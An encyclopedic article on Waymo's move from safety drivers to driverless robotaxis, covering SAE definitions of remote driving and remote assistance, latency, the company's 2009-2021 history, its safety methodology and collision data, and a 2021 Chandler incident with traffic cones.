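# Waymo's removal of safety drivers and its continued use of remote human assistance

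## Safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants

Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It first ran cars with that seat empty in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017, opened the service there to the public in October 2020 and, by its own count, was operating in six major US cities by February 2026. Throughout this time, it has kept a staff of remote workers whom the cars can contact when a situation on the road is unclear. Waymo used to call this staff "fleet response", a name still in common use, but now usually calls the work "remote assistance". Waymo says these workers advise the cars and never drive them.

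Most of the terms needed to judge that claim come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. SAE, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization. Companies follow it voluntarily. It classifies systems but sets no safety requirements, so a remote operation can meet the definition of assistance and still be unsafe.

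### One short drive

SAE International uses the term *dynamic driving task* for the moment-to-moment work of driving once a trip has begun. This includes split-second corrections to steering and speed, and tactical decisions such as whether to pass a cyclist now or after the junction. It also includes watching the road, even when nothing is happening. The task excludes choices that SAE calls strategic, such as where to go and when to leave, although these are part of driving in the everyday sense.

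An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that can do all of this work on a sustained basis. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. The conditions an ADS is designed for are its *operational design domain*. They might include certain streets, a maximum speed and no heavy snow.

If a sensor failure prevents the ADS from finishing a trip, it has to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A parking space at the kerb would be ideal. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, SAE International also accepts a stop in the car's travel lane, so a car in a minimal risk condition can still block the street.

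SAE International's Level 3 and Level 4 of driving automation differ in how the car gets to that stop. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the ADS must manage the stop alone. A system that even occasionally relies on a person to take over in this way is Level 3, whether that person is in the car or in a remote office. So a company that claims Level 4 for its robotaxis cannot also count its remote staff as backup drivers.

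SAE International calls a car "driverless" if it is empty or if no one inside is driving or standing by to drive, so the term does not rule out remote driving or assistance. Waymo prefers "fully autonomous", but SAE International avoids "autonomous", partly because the word obscures whether a car depends on outside help for important functions.

### Three jobs

Three kinds of worker can help such a car along, and their jobs differ in ways that matter when something goes wrong.

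| | Safety driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The road itself, through the windscreen | Camera pictures, slightly late | Camera pictures, with a request from the ADS |
| Who starts the contact | Nobody; the person watches all the time | The ADS, the person or the company, depending on the service | The ADS |
| Who moves the car | The ADS, until the person takes over | The person, wholly or in part | The ADS |
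| If the person does nothing | The ADS drives on, mistakes included | The person's share of the driving goes undone, unless an automatic safeguard steps in | The ADS resolves the problem itself, waits, or finds a place to stop |

The safety driver (Waymo also says vehicle operator or autonomous specialist) has the wheel and pedals within reach and must notice trouble without being prompted. This demands a lot of attention, but it covers a kind of error that the two remote roles may miss. An ADS that confidently misreads a scene sends no request for help. A safety driver can see the mistake coming and brake, while a remote assistant will learn of it later, if at all. When a company removes the safety driver, the remote assistant does not take over catching errors in real time, so the ADS has to be good enough to operate without that check. SAE International classifies a system by its intended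 design, so a Level 4 system under test remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Removing that driver changes the risk considerably without changing the system's level.

Section 3.24 of the standard defines *remote driving* as a distant person performing part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, or taking over when the ADS can no longer continue. This includes braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. The remote driver also monitors the road, or completes that monitoring, and may overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Many people call this teleoperation, but SAE International avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently.

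The definition of a remote driver does not require a steering wheel and pedals, although the safety engineer Phil Koopman describes a remote driver using them at a distant desk in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. One of SAE International's examples is a car owner who stands on the pavement and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. The owner never steers, but counts as a remote driver because they watch for anything that enters the car's path and let go of the button if a dog runs in. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, even if the ADS obeys, because the officer has only changed the conditions to which the ADS responds.

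Under a definition that BSI (2023), the British standards body, adapted from the Law Commission's advice to government, a person out of sight of the car is driving it remotely even if they only monitor its surroundings with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. A worker who never touches a control could therefore be a remote driver, depending on whether anyone was relying on them to step in.

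Remote driving is a commercial service in some places. Hans (2025), who works for the remote-driving company Vay, studied it on city streets in Las Vegas with safety drivers in the cars, and classified 183 cases in which a safety driver intervened because of the remote driver's performance. Remote drivers can therefore need safety drivers too, but the error rate cannot be calculated from these cases without the total distance driven.

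Robotaxi companies differ on whether to allow remote driving. In February and March 2026, seven firms developing driverless vehicles, including Aurora (2026), Tesla and Waymo, described their remote staff in letters to US senator Edward Markey. Tesla lets its staff drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving, citing the SAE definitions.

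Waymo relies on the definition of *remote assistance* in section 3.23. Under that definition, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice, in response to an event, so that the trip can continue when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. SAE International adds that the ADS performs the complete dynamic driving task even while it is receiving help. The advice may include a new goal or task for the ADS. Choosing the destination is a separate job, called dispatching, even when the same worker does both.

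The definition comes with two examples. In the first, the ADS has stopped for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the ADS to proceed. In the second, the car meets unannounced roadworks, and the assistant provides a new path around them. The assistant gives the ADS a fact and permission to proceed in the first case, but most of the argument about remote assistance concerns cases like the second, where the assistant provides something closer to a plan.

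Companies often respond to this worry by saying that the ADS "remains in control". SAE International strongly discourages that use of "control" because the word means different things in law, engineering and ordinary speech. Asking which person or system performs each part of the task is more informative. Koopman makes this point in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is already doing some of the driving.

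### What a delay does

A practical reason Waymo gives for avoiding remote driving is that it is "far more sensitive to latency" than remote assistance. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the person. Waymo has an interest in saying this, but some arithmetic supports the claim.

A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and the driver's commands take time to reach the car. If the picture takes time *a* to arrive, the driver takes *r* to react and the command takes *b* to return, a car moving at speed *v* travels *v* × (*a* + *r* + *b*) before it responds. For a driver in the seat, *a* and *b* are practically zero. At 250 milliseconds each way, Waymo's own median figure for staff abroad, the link adds half a second. In that time a car travels 6.7 metres at 30 mph, which is more than its own length, and about 14.5 metres at 65 mph. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for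 remote drivers, it travels a little over 2 metres, which helps explain why a company that permits remote driving would limit it to such speeds.

Delay also makes steering harder. A driver turns the wheel, sees what happens and adjusts, many times a minute. With a half-second delay, a remote driver sees the effect of one correction only after the moment for the next has passed, and tends to turn too far and then too far back. The delay also varies with the network, so even a practised remote driver cannot simply allow for it.

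For a remote assistant, the same half-second delay adds to an exchange that already takes several seconds, and the car can brake without waiting for the answer. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that even if a worker's picture is out of date, the car will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. Waymo describes a similar check. These are the companies' accounts of their own designs, but the principle is sound wherever the ADS can test the advice against its sensors. For example, the ADS can detect a cyclist who has ridden into a path since the assistant proposed it.

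The principle is weaker when the ADS requests help because its own reading is uncertain. If it cannot tell whether a light is red or green, it has little basis for detecting that a person's answer is wrong, or that the answer was right half a second ago but the light has since changed. Remote assistance tolerates delay well as long as the advice concerns things that do not change in the meantime or that the ADS can verify for itself.

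A remote assistant's failure to answer is a different problem from a late answer. Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, requires that a missing answer should not affect safety; the lorry would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. It is a much harder problem if a remote driver stops responding in the middle of a turn, because the car is then moving without the person who was steering it.

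### A lorry in the lane

On a street with one lane in each direction, a car behind a stopped lorry with its hazard lights on can get past only by crossing the centre line into oncoming traffic. Human drivers deal with this every day, but it can be awkward for an ADS because a lorry waiting in a queue looks much like one whose driver has left to deliver a parcel, and pulling out to overtake a queue would be a mistake.

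With a safety driver aboard, the ADS may start to pass the lorry by itself while the safety driver watches the street, ready to take the wheel. If the car pulls out in front of a van, the safety driver brakes. If the car sits behind the lorry for too long, the safety driver drives round it and hands the task back to the ADS. Nobody sends a request or waits for a reply. But if the safety driver also fails to notice the van, nobody else can correct the mistake.

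A remote driver takes over the stopped car and steers it across the line while watching a screen. Judging the gap in oncoming traffic is the hard part, because the video and the driver's commands both arrive late. With a quarter-second delay in each direction, a van approaching at 30 mph is 3.4 metres nearer than it looks, and 6.7 metres nearer by the time a command reaches the car. The driver's reaction time adds to that distance. The driver has to keep watching and steering until the car is back on its own side. If the connection fails while the car is in the oncoming lane, only an automatic safeguard can get it out or stop it.

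Under remote assistance, the ADS stops behind the lorry and sends camera images with a request for help. The assistant notices the open tailgate and either replies that the lorry is parked or marks a path around it. The ADS still lets the van pass, pulls out when its own sensors show a clear lane, and can hold back if another vehicle turns the corner. If nobody replies, the car waits until the lorry leaves or the ADS finds its own way past. Waiting delays the passenger and leaves a second obstacle for the traffic behind, but it does not put the car in the van's path.

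It is less obvious who decided to cross the centre line. The ADS picked the moment and steered, but the assistant judged that it should cross, and SAE International lists planning manoeuvres as part of the dynamic driving task. Yet SAE's roadworks example treats a person who supplies a new path as an assistant. These positions are consistent only if the path is a proposal that the ADS then plans and checks for itself. That interpretation is harder to defend if the ADS would never have crossed the line without a human's approval. May Mobility, which also wrote to Senator Markey, described such an arrangement, saying that its assistants may approve choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

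Waymo's claim therefore has to be tested against particular cases, some much more complicated than a parked lorry, to see whether its remote staff only advise or whether some of what they do amounts to driving. Another question is whether Waymo plans to keep people on call for as long as its cars run, or expects the cars to eventually stop needing them.

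## 2009 to 2019: from supervised testing to the first cars without a safety driver

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Google's founders challenged a small group of engineers to have a car drive ten difficult routes around San Francisco, each about 100 miles long, without human intervention. The team managed it within about a year, according to a 2019 speech by John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive (Waymo, 2019). The engineers then looked for a product to sell, and their first idea kept a human in charge.

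### The commuters who stopped watching

The product was a car that would drive itself on the freeway while its owner supervised. In the autumn of 2012, Google lent Lexus cars fitted with the system to employees who volunteered to commute in them. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), a post from the project's last years inside Google, describes the arrangement. Volunteers drove to the freeway, merged by hand, settled into a single lane and switched the system on. They then had to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any moment, as they had promised in writing, and they knew cameras were filming them.

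Fortune (2016) reported that Chris Urmson, who directed the project, put the number of employee volunteers at 140. One of them, a Porsche owner who had called the project "stupid", did not want to give the car back. Another found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the volunteers also stopped paying attention. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. In Frankfurt, Krafcik showed films of other employees texting and putting on make-up, and of one asleep at 90 km/h (56 mph). He said the film of the sleeping employee led Google to shut the project down after a few weeks of testing.

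Waymo's accounts of the trial differ slightly. Krafcik placed it in early 2013, not 2012, so he may have been describing a later stage. Waymo's first safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), calls the system Level 3, but SAE International would class it as Level 2 because the volunteers had to watch the road constantly.

Google considered ways of keeping drivers engaged, but an alarm would have solved only part of the problem. The 2015 post cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to safely retake control, and a US government study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 500 metres in 17 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel in time may still not know what is around the car. Krafcik told reporters that the employees had "lost contextual awareness", according to Arab News' *Google ditched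 autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*.

Waymo calls this the handoff problem, and it gets worse as the software improves, because the driver has less to do, trusts the system more and is less prepared for the rare moment when it fails. The problem was a setback for Google's team. In a Wall Street Journal interview excerpted in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* (2015), Astro Teller, who ran Google's experimental laboratory, recalled that in 2012 the team believed it had a car that could drive itself safely on highways. Krafcik said that in 2013 Google committed to a car that would not need a licensed driver or any monitoring of one. The engineers also liked the idea of carrying people who cannot drive.

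Mary Cummings, a Duke University researcher on human supervision of automated driving, similarly told Matousek, in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*, that people would never intervene reliably enough to make such systems safe. Google's published evidence did not fully support its own conclusion, since it included anecdotes and film clips but no count of how many of the 140 employees had stopped watching. Google still used human supervision in its own testing, with trained test drivers at the wheel of its cars for years afterwards.

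### Steve Mahan's ride in Austin

Google designed the Firefly around the new aim. It was a two-seater with a top speed of 25 mph, intended to have no steering wheel or pedals. On 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in one alone from a park to a doctor's office in Austin, Texas. He had ridden in the project's cars before, in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and in 2014 in a closed car park. The engineer who had accompanied him in 2012 watched the Austin ride from the pavement. That engineer's account, Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), reports that the Firefly passed a school bus and a pedestrian with a pushchair, crossed four-way stops and turned left through gaps in oncoming traffic.

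Google examined the car's performance for six months before letting Mahan ride alone, according to NZ Herald's *Google says it has driven more than 2 million miles*. KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016) reported that Google then kept the ride quiet for more than a year. The company announced the ride in December 2016, when the project left Google to become Waymo, a separate business under Alphabet. Waymo (2016) called the ride the signal that it could shift from basic technical work towards offering a service.

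The ride showed that the car could complete a low-speed trip through ordinary traffic with nobody aboard who could take over, but not how often such trips would go wrong. Waymo's *From post-it note to prototype* (2017) describes it as the first and only ride of its kind in a Firefly without controls. Over the next year, the fleet drove another million miles with test drivers. Waymo replaced the Firefly in 2017 with Chrysler Pacifica minivans, which could travel at full speed and came from an ordinary production line.

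### Empty driver's seats in Chandler

Waymo had tested Pacificas in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, since 2016. In April 2017 it invited members of the public to ride in them through an "early rider" programme, with a test driver at the wheel. On 7 November 2017, Krafcik announced that some of the minivans were running with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017) reports that these tests had begun on 19 October with a single van.

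However, a Waymo employee sat in the back of the van, who could not steer but could press a button to bring it safely to a stop. Waymo pointed out that any passenger could press the button. The van still counted as driverless as long as nobody was relying on the employee to watch for hazards.

Reports of how many vans ran without a safety driver vary widely. In its announcement, Waymo referred to "a subset of our fleet". When pressed for a number, the company would say only that it was more than one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business carried as *Waymo's Self-Driving Milepost*. Korosec (2017), in *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, put the number at about 100, but Krisher reported that Waymo's Phoenix fleet had 100 vehicles in total. By March 2018, Fortune (2018) was reporting "dozens" of empty minivans.

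The figure of 100 for November 2017 is almost certainly wrong. Krafcik told reporters in October 2020 that it had taken two years to get three cars running driverless at the same time in Phoenix, and another year to reach a hundred. Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers* quotes him just after a reference to Mahan's ride. If he was counting from that ride, Waymo had about three driverless cars in late 2017 and a hundred a year later. If he was counting from the Chandler announcement, Waymo reached both milestones later still.

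Chandler suited such an attempt. Phoenix has no snow and little rain, and the analyst Sam Abuelsamid told Krisher that Waymo knew its system was not ready for bad weather. Chandler's streets are mostly wide and straight, and Waymo had already made detailed maps of about 100 square miles in and around the suburb. The mayor supported the tests, and state rules were more favorable than California's. California did not accept applications for driverless testing until April 2018, and its testing permit barred companies from charging passengers. Arizona required no such permit, and its governor had told state agencies in 2015 to support self-driving tests.

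Waymo's cars also had to handle equipment failures without a driver. According to the company's safety report, each minivan had backup steering, braking and power, and a second computer that would bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one failed. Consumer Reports noted that no independent party had verified Waymo's judgement that the cars were safe enough for the public.

### The first remote staff

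Waymo had people in an operations centre to help when a car was working properly but could not make sense of the road ahead. Its safety report of October 2017 states that the cars could contact the centre "to gather more information about road conditions" while remaining responsible for the driving task at all times. The cars did not need a constant connection to operate safely, and Waymo had isolated the computers that determine their movements from their wireless links. In November, the company similarly told Krisher that an operations team could answer queries from the cars' computers, but that the cars would make the driving decisions.

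These statements did not completely rule out remote driving, which was a real possibility at the time. California had proposed rules that would let the human backup for a driverless car sit elsewhere, provided that this person could bring the car to a safe state, according to SlashGear's *Waymo's Self-Driving Safety Report Is All About Reassuring Passengers*.

In April 2018, Waymo filed its *Application Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018) with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The state's rules allowed a "remote operator" to perform the dynamic driving task but did not require it. Waymo wrote in a footnote that it had no such function and did not intend to have one. It gave safety as a reason and added that its cars already handled the whole task themselves. The company's claim that its remote staff do not drive therefore dates from at least April 2018, before it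 launched a commercial service and years before the disputes of 2026.

The application also describes the "Fleet Response Specialists", who held driving licences and monitored the status of Waymo's cars in real time during all self-driving tests, including those with a safety driver. They trained for three weeks, spending the first in classes and watching an experienced colleague at work. In the second week they learned to handle collision alerts and began answering real cases beside an instructor. In the third they practised escalating difficult cases, then took a final assessment. If a car detected a collision, it notified these specialists, who would call the emergency services if necessary. A separate rider support team spoke to passengers and the police.

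The earliest training dates on Waymo's list are from June 2017, four months before the first van ran without a driver. Dozens more trainees had followed by April 2018. Waymo thus started building its remote staff before it removed the driver, and planned to use remote staff with its driverless vans.

Constant monitoring goes further than SAE International's definition of remote assistance, in which help responds to an event. But if the specialists had no means of steering or braking, as the footnote implies, they could not have served as remote safety drivers. Waymo had stated plainly that its staff would not drive, but the application is much less clear about what they could tell a car to do. It refers to "assisting" cars and responding to "scenarios" without listing the possible instructions. When California granted the permit in October 2018, Waymo (2018) explained that a car that did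 not understand a situation would stop and contact its support staff for help in resolving it. That help could include much more than information about road conditions.

### Waymo One launches with safety drivers

In November 2017, Waymo promised to invite the public into its driverless cars "over the next few months". Dmitri Dolgov, its vice-president of engineering, said the minivans could handle any situation, however challenging, according to a press report that Consumer Watchdog reproduced as *Look, Ma, No Anything Whatsoever*. As late as September 2018, a spokeswoman said the coming Phoenix service would be fully driverless and open to the public, according to Ars Technica's *Even self-driving leader Waymo is struggling to reach full autonomy* (2018).

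The service, Waymo One, launched on 5 December 2018 with a safety driver in the front seat. At first it was open only to people already in the early rider programme, who could summon a car by app within an area of about 100 square miles for roughly the price of an Uber or Lyft. Ray Stern of the Phoenix New Times wrote that Waymo had missed Krafcik's stated goal of a fully driverless fleet by the end of the year. The blog 4brad noted that Waymo One customers could bring friends along and no longer had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

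Accounts from the time suggest that the cars drove cautiously and unevenly. Reuters found its test ride "slow and jerky at times", according to *Waymo Will Not Publicly Launch in 2019, Opens Insider Program Instead* (LizardRock, 2018). A Waymo One customer named Carl told Futurism that he trusted both the car and the person behind the wheel, who would keep him safe in the meantime. The same article described the cars as less aggressive than typical Phoenix drivers. These few people's impressions cannot show how often the safety drivers had to step in.

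Waymo's safety report describes a left turn on a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, next to Chandler, where the car has to find a gap in oncoming traffic at a five-lane intersection. Turning too early endangers other people, but waiting too long frustrates the drivers behind. Waymo rebuilt the intersection in simulation and had its software practise the turn thousands of times, varying the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights. Waymo reported that the software learned to edge forward and turn confidently. However, a taxi service meets many such intersections every day, along with some that nobody has thought to simulate.

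Waymo could run driverless cars in 2017 and still need safety drivers a year later partly because a company can choose the conditions of a test, while a taxi has to go wherever in the service area its customer wants. In its California application, for example, Waymo reserved the right to limit driverless testing to certain hours, slower roads and road features that it had already validated. Krafcik expressed confidence in 2017 that the system could handle all situations on public roads, but said in 2019 that there were "no shortcuts" to scale, safety and robustness.

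### Driverless rides under non-disclosure agreements

Fortune reported in March 2018 that some early riders could hail a van with nobody at the wheel, in what it called a small programme. According to Transport Topics, more regular service began in the summer of 2019, when Waymo started carrying a select group of a few hundred early riders without safety drivers. By September, Waymo One had more than 1,000 riders, and Krafcik was still describing the driverless testing since 2017 as "small scale". In October, Waymo emailed customers in the Phoenix suburbs to tell them that completely driverless cars were on the way.

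These paid trips, some on high-speed roads, covered an area that Waymo (2020) described as larger than the city of San Francisco. Waymo One customers outside the early rider group still travelled with a safety driver. The early riders gave Waymo feedback but, unlike those customers, could not publicly discuss their trips, including any in which the car stopped and waited for remote help. As a result, most of what is known about the first regular driverless service comes from Waymo itself.

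In 2020, driverless trips for early riders made up only 5 to 10 per cent of Waymo's rides until October, when the company opened them to the public. By then its cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles on public roads, only 74,000 of them without a safety driver on board.

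## 2020 and 2021: driverless service opens to the public in Chandler

Before the pandemic, Waymo gave between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week in the Phoenix suburbs, according to The Nation Thailand's *Waymo to launch fully driverless service to the public* (2020). Early riders' driverless trips made up 5 to 10 per cent of the total, or between 50 and 200 a week.

Covid-19 made safety drivers a health risk because they shared a small cabin with passengers. On 17 March 2020, Waymo stopped its Phoenix rides with safety drivers but kept the driverless ones going, as Transport Topics reported in *Waymo Pauses Most Operations in Response to COVID-19*. Three days later, Waymo suspended the driverless rides too, according to a company statement quoted in Stern's *Waymo Suspends All Operations in Arizona Due to COVID-19*.

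### Every ride driverless, for a while

On 8 October 2020, Waymo reopened the service to the public with nobody in the driver's seat. Any existing Waymo One customer could hail a driverless minivan, bring friends and post a video of the trip online. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reported that Waymo had about 1,500 customers before the pandemic and a fleet of more than 300 vehicles. Waymo said it would admit new customers over the following weeks, and later added a note to its announcement that anyone in the US could download the app and book a ride in the service area.

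The driverless cars covered about 50 square miles, half the area that Waymo One had served with safety drivers. Every ride was driverless partly because the pandemic had ruled out rides with safety drivers. Waymo planned to bring safety drivers back later in the year, once it had fitted barriers between the front and rear seats, so that it could carry more people over a larger area. Hawkins (2020), in *Waymo will allow more people to ride in its fully driverless vehicles*, took the company's promise that all its rides would be driverless "in the near term" as a goal for the whole fleet, but Krafcik told reporters that it would hold for "several weeks, perhaps a month or more".

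Waymo had also pulled back from driverless service before. Hawkins cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that by mid-2018 the company was putting safety drivers back into cars that had been running without them. This time, passengers could publicly share what happened if a ride went wrong.

### How Waymo decided that the driver could go

Waymo published its reasoning later that month, after public rides had begun. In *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020), Waymo introduced two papers by its staff and said it had applied their methods before the opening. The first, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), describes the tests and the decision. It sorts the evidence into three layers: hardware, the behaviour of the driving software, and operations.

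The hardware layer has to make up for the lack of a driver's physical strength. If the power steering or part of the braking system fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still steer and brake by force. An empty car has to detect the fault itself and keep enough steering and braking to stop safely, so the minivans have backup systems. If the main system fails completely, lower-level computers apply the brakes. After a milder failure, the ADS keeps driving until it reaches a suitable place to stop, such as a side street.

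Waymo evaluated the software by measuring whether the car avoided crashes, finished its trips and obeyed traffic rules. Engineers first looked for hazards in the design, including cases where two parts work as intended but interact badly. They then tested the software in thousands of simulated emergencies that required immediate braking or swerving, and compared its responses with those of a model of a human driver in the same situation. The model's reaction times and braking came from recordings of real people driving.

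The last stage was a simulated deployment, Webb and colleagues' term for estimating how the software would have performed if Waymo had released it without safety drivers in a particular area. One method replays old driving logs through the new software. It covers many miles quickly, but all of the new software's driving is simulated. The other method sends the cars out with safety drivers and simulates only the moments after a driver takes over. This is slower but more credible, because the software actually drives almost the whole way.

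Waymo then needed a human standard to compare the results with. Webb and colleagues chose a competent, careful driver on the same kinds of road, because they considered it too easy to pass the ordinary driving test or to beat drivers who are drunk, distracted or asleep. They gave most weight to crashes that could seriously hurt someone. They admit that the comparison is difficult, because crash records rarely match the exact conditions in which the cars drive.

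The operations layer covers what happens once the cars are in service, including remote assistance, fatigue rules for safety drivers and work with the police. Engineers on call day and night could take all or part of the fleet off the road.

Waymo makes a separate "readiness determination" for each new software version, each significant expansion of the operational design domain and each move from supervised to driverless operation. It sets performance criteria in advance, estimates how the ADS will do on each, and then relies on its engineers and safety staff to judge the results together. Problems that need senior attention go to a Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. Waymo delays any change that would not leave an "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive safety standards. It introduces approved changes on a small scale and then expands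 them, which fits the 50-square-mile service area of October 2020.

This is a sensible procedure, but nobody outside the company could check the result. Webb and colleagues publish none of the thresholds the cars had to meet, and they describe the specific test scenarios and metrics as proprietary. They also point out that there was no widely accepted answer to how safe is safe enough. Waymo therefore both chose the standard and judged whether it had met it, and Arizona required no permit for driverless cars.

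### Remote staff in the safety argument

Webb and colleagues define driverless operation more strictly than SAE International does. Their definition leaves no part of the driving task to a human driver, "whether in the vehicle or at a remote location". They repeat Waymo's 2018 position that its remote staff cannot drive the cars, and add that the automated driving system (ADS) does not need remote help with anything safety-critical or sensitive to delay. The remote staff confirm what the ADS has detected and supply context. Hawkins described employees who watched live pictures from each car's eight cameras and could help "with the push of a button".

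The paper describes a broader role for remote staff than Waymo's earlier public descriptions, which had mostly been about providing information. According to a footnote, fleet response may give the ADS "information and direction". The main text gives the example of a remote assistant directing a car to pull over and stop, perhaps because a road is closed far ahead. This still counts as remote assistance under the SAE definition, since the ADS chooses the spot and does the steering. It is harder to reconcile with the statement in the same passage that the ADS is responsible for every driving decision, because stopping is a driving decision in the ordinary sense and a person makes it in this example.

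The more important claim is that remote staff helped only with matters that were not safety-critical. This means Waymo did not rely on them to prevent crashes, so the case for removing the safety driver had to rest on the ADS alone.

### Forty-seven contacts

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles there between January 2019 and September 2020. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph, and the driverless cars ran day and night but not in heavy rain or dust storms.

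The readiness paper's total of 74,000 driverless miles is slightly higher because it includes Waymo's driverless driving before 2019. The difference implies that this earlier driving, including the Austin ride and more than a year of tests in Chandler, came to about 9,000 miles at most.

Schwall and colleagues counted every contact between a Waymo car and anything else, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a parked van. But a safety driver who brakes in time leaves no collision to count, so they also estimated what would have happened without each takeover. They fed the car's position, speed and sensor recordings into a simulator and ran the same version of the software for a few more seconds. If the simulated car's path crossed that of another road user, they checked whether the other person would have reacted. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian who was not going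 to cross, while the safety driver kept going. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so the recorded path of that car would run into the simulated Waymo. A model of human reactions replaced the recorded path with one where the driver behind could brake or swerve.

More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest, with the real collisions, made 47 events.

| Severity class | Injury risk | Real | Simulated |
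|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injury likely | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag | At least a 10 per cent chance of a minor injury or worse | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag in any vehicle | The same class, but a harder impact | 3 | 5 |
| S2 and S3 | More serious injuries, up to critical ones | 0 | 0 |

Two of the simulated events were real collisions that would have been worse without the safety driver. In the other 27, if the simulations are right, the safety driver prevented a contact, about once every 226,000 miles. The Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove* concludes that the safety drivers anticipated danger better than the software in those cases. That is a fair measure of what Waymo gave up by removing them, although Schwall and colleagues warn that Waymo's safety drivers probably avoid collisions better than ordinary motorists because their job was to watch for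 trouble.

Other people caused most of the 47 events. In all eight of the most severe ones, another driver made a mistake, such as running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. In the wrong-way case, the simulated Waymo had already stopped when the other car hit it at 29 mph. No Waymo left the road or hit a fixed object, pedestrian or cyclist. Schwall told reporters that others had made errors or broken rules in all 47 events, though he and his colleagues wrote "nearly all" in their paper. In three events, a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo that had just stopped, and Schwall and colleagues accept that the Waymo may have stopped in a way the other person did not expect.

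### What 65,000 miles could show

Only one of the 47 events happened in driverless operation. In September 2020 another car hit a Waymo from behind as the Waymo slowed down, and the striking car's airbag went off. One collision in 65,000 miles is too little data for a meaningful rate. The supervised cars had 46 real or simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one in about 133,000 miles. At that rate, the driverless cars would have had about half a contact on average. Schwall and colleagues also extended the driverless period to the end of September to include this collision, which was candid but makes the rate even less meaningful.

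The evidence on serious crashes is even weaker. When an event has not occurred in *n* miles, a common statistical rule puts its highest plausible rate at about 3/*n* per mile, with 95 per cent confidence. Zero serious crashes in 65,000 driverless miles is therefore compatible with one every 22,000 miles, which would be a terrible record. Even zero in 6.1 million supervised miles, simulations included, only rules out a rate worse than about one in two million. Schwall and colleagues say that their mileage cannot support conclusions about the frequency of serious crashes, and that Waymo relied on simulation and closed-course tests for those.

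The driverless miles showed that the cars could make ordinary trips on these roads, and the supervised miles gave some idea of how often minor collisions would occur without a safety driver. But this evidence was for the 2019 software, not the version that Waymo opened to the public in October 2020. Brad Templeton, who writes the 4brad blog, was more enthusiastic. He argued in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* that Waymo should already have deployed at scale, at least in simple suburbs like Chandler. Waymo did not pass a million driverless miles until January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Its crash statistics covered 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

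The method also left out takeovers that would not have led to a collision, and more miles would not have fixed this. If a safety driver took the wheel because the car was stuck behind some cones, the simulated car stayed where it was and hit nothing, so the takeover did not appear in the results. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo tracked how often cars failed to finish a trip, and why, but they give no figures. Neither paper reports how often the cars asked fleet response for help, or how often the help was wrong.

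### The cones in Chandler

Joel Johnson, who filmed his Waymo rides for YouTube, recorded one of these failures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 347* dates it to 6 May 2021. The minivan was supposed to turn right onto a larger road in Chandler, where traffic cones closed the right-hand lane. It stopped at the stop sign and did not turn.

The ADS asked fleet response for help, and a specialist sent guidance to revise the car's trajectory, according to CNN Business' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*. The minivan eventually made the turn but stopped again, blocking part of a lane. Four minutes later it backed up a little and blocked more of the lane. Other drivers crossed a double yellow line to get around it, and some honked. By then a Waymo employee had told Johnson over the car's speakers that a roadside crew was coming, according to Engadget's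 *Waymo had to rescue an autonomous van*.

A construction crew collected the cones in front of the minivan, which stayed where it was for several more minutes, then drove off just as the roadside crew arrived. "Are we moving?" asked the employee over the speakers. The minivan stopped among more cones further down the road, and when the roadside crew caught up, it pulled away again for a short distance. On the crew's third attempt, a worker got in and drove Johnson to his destination, about 20 minutes late.

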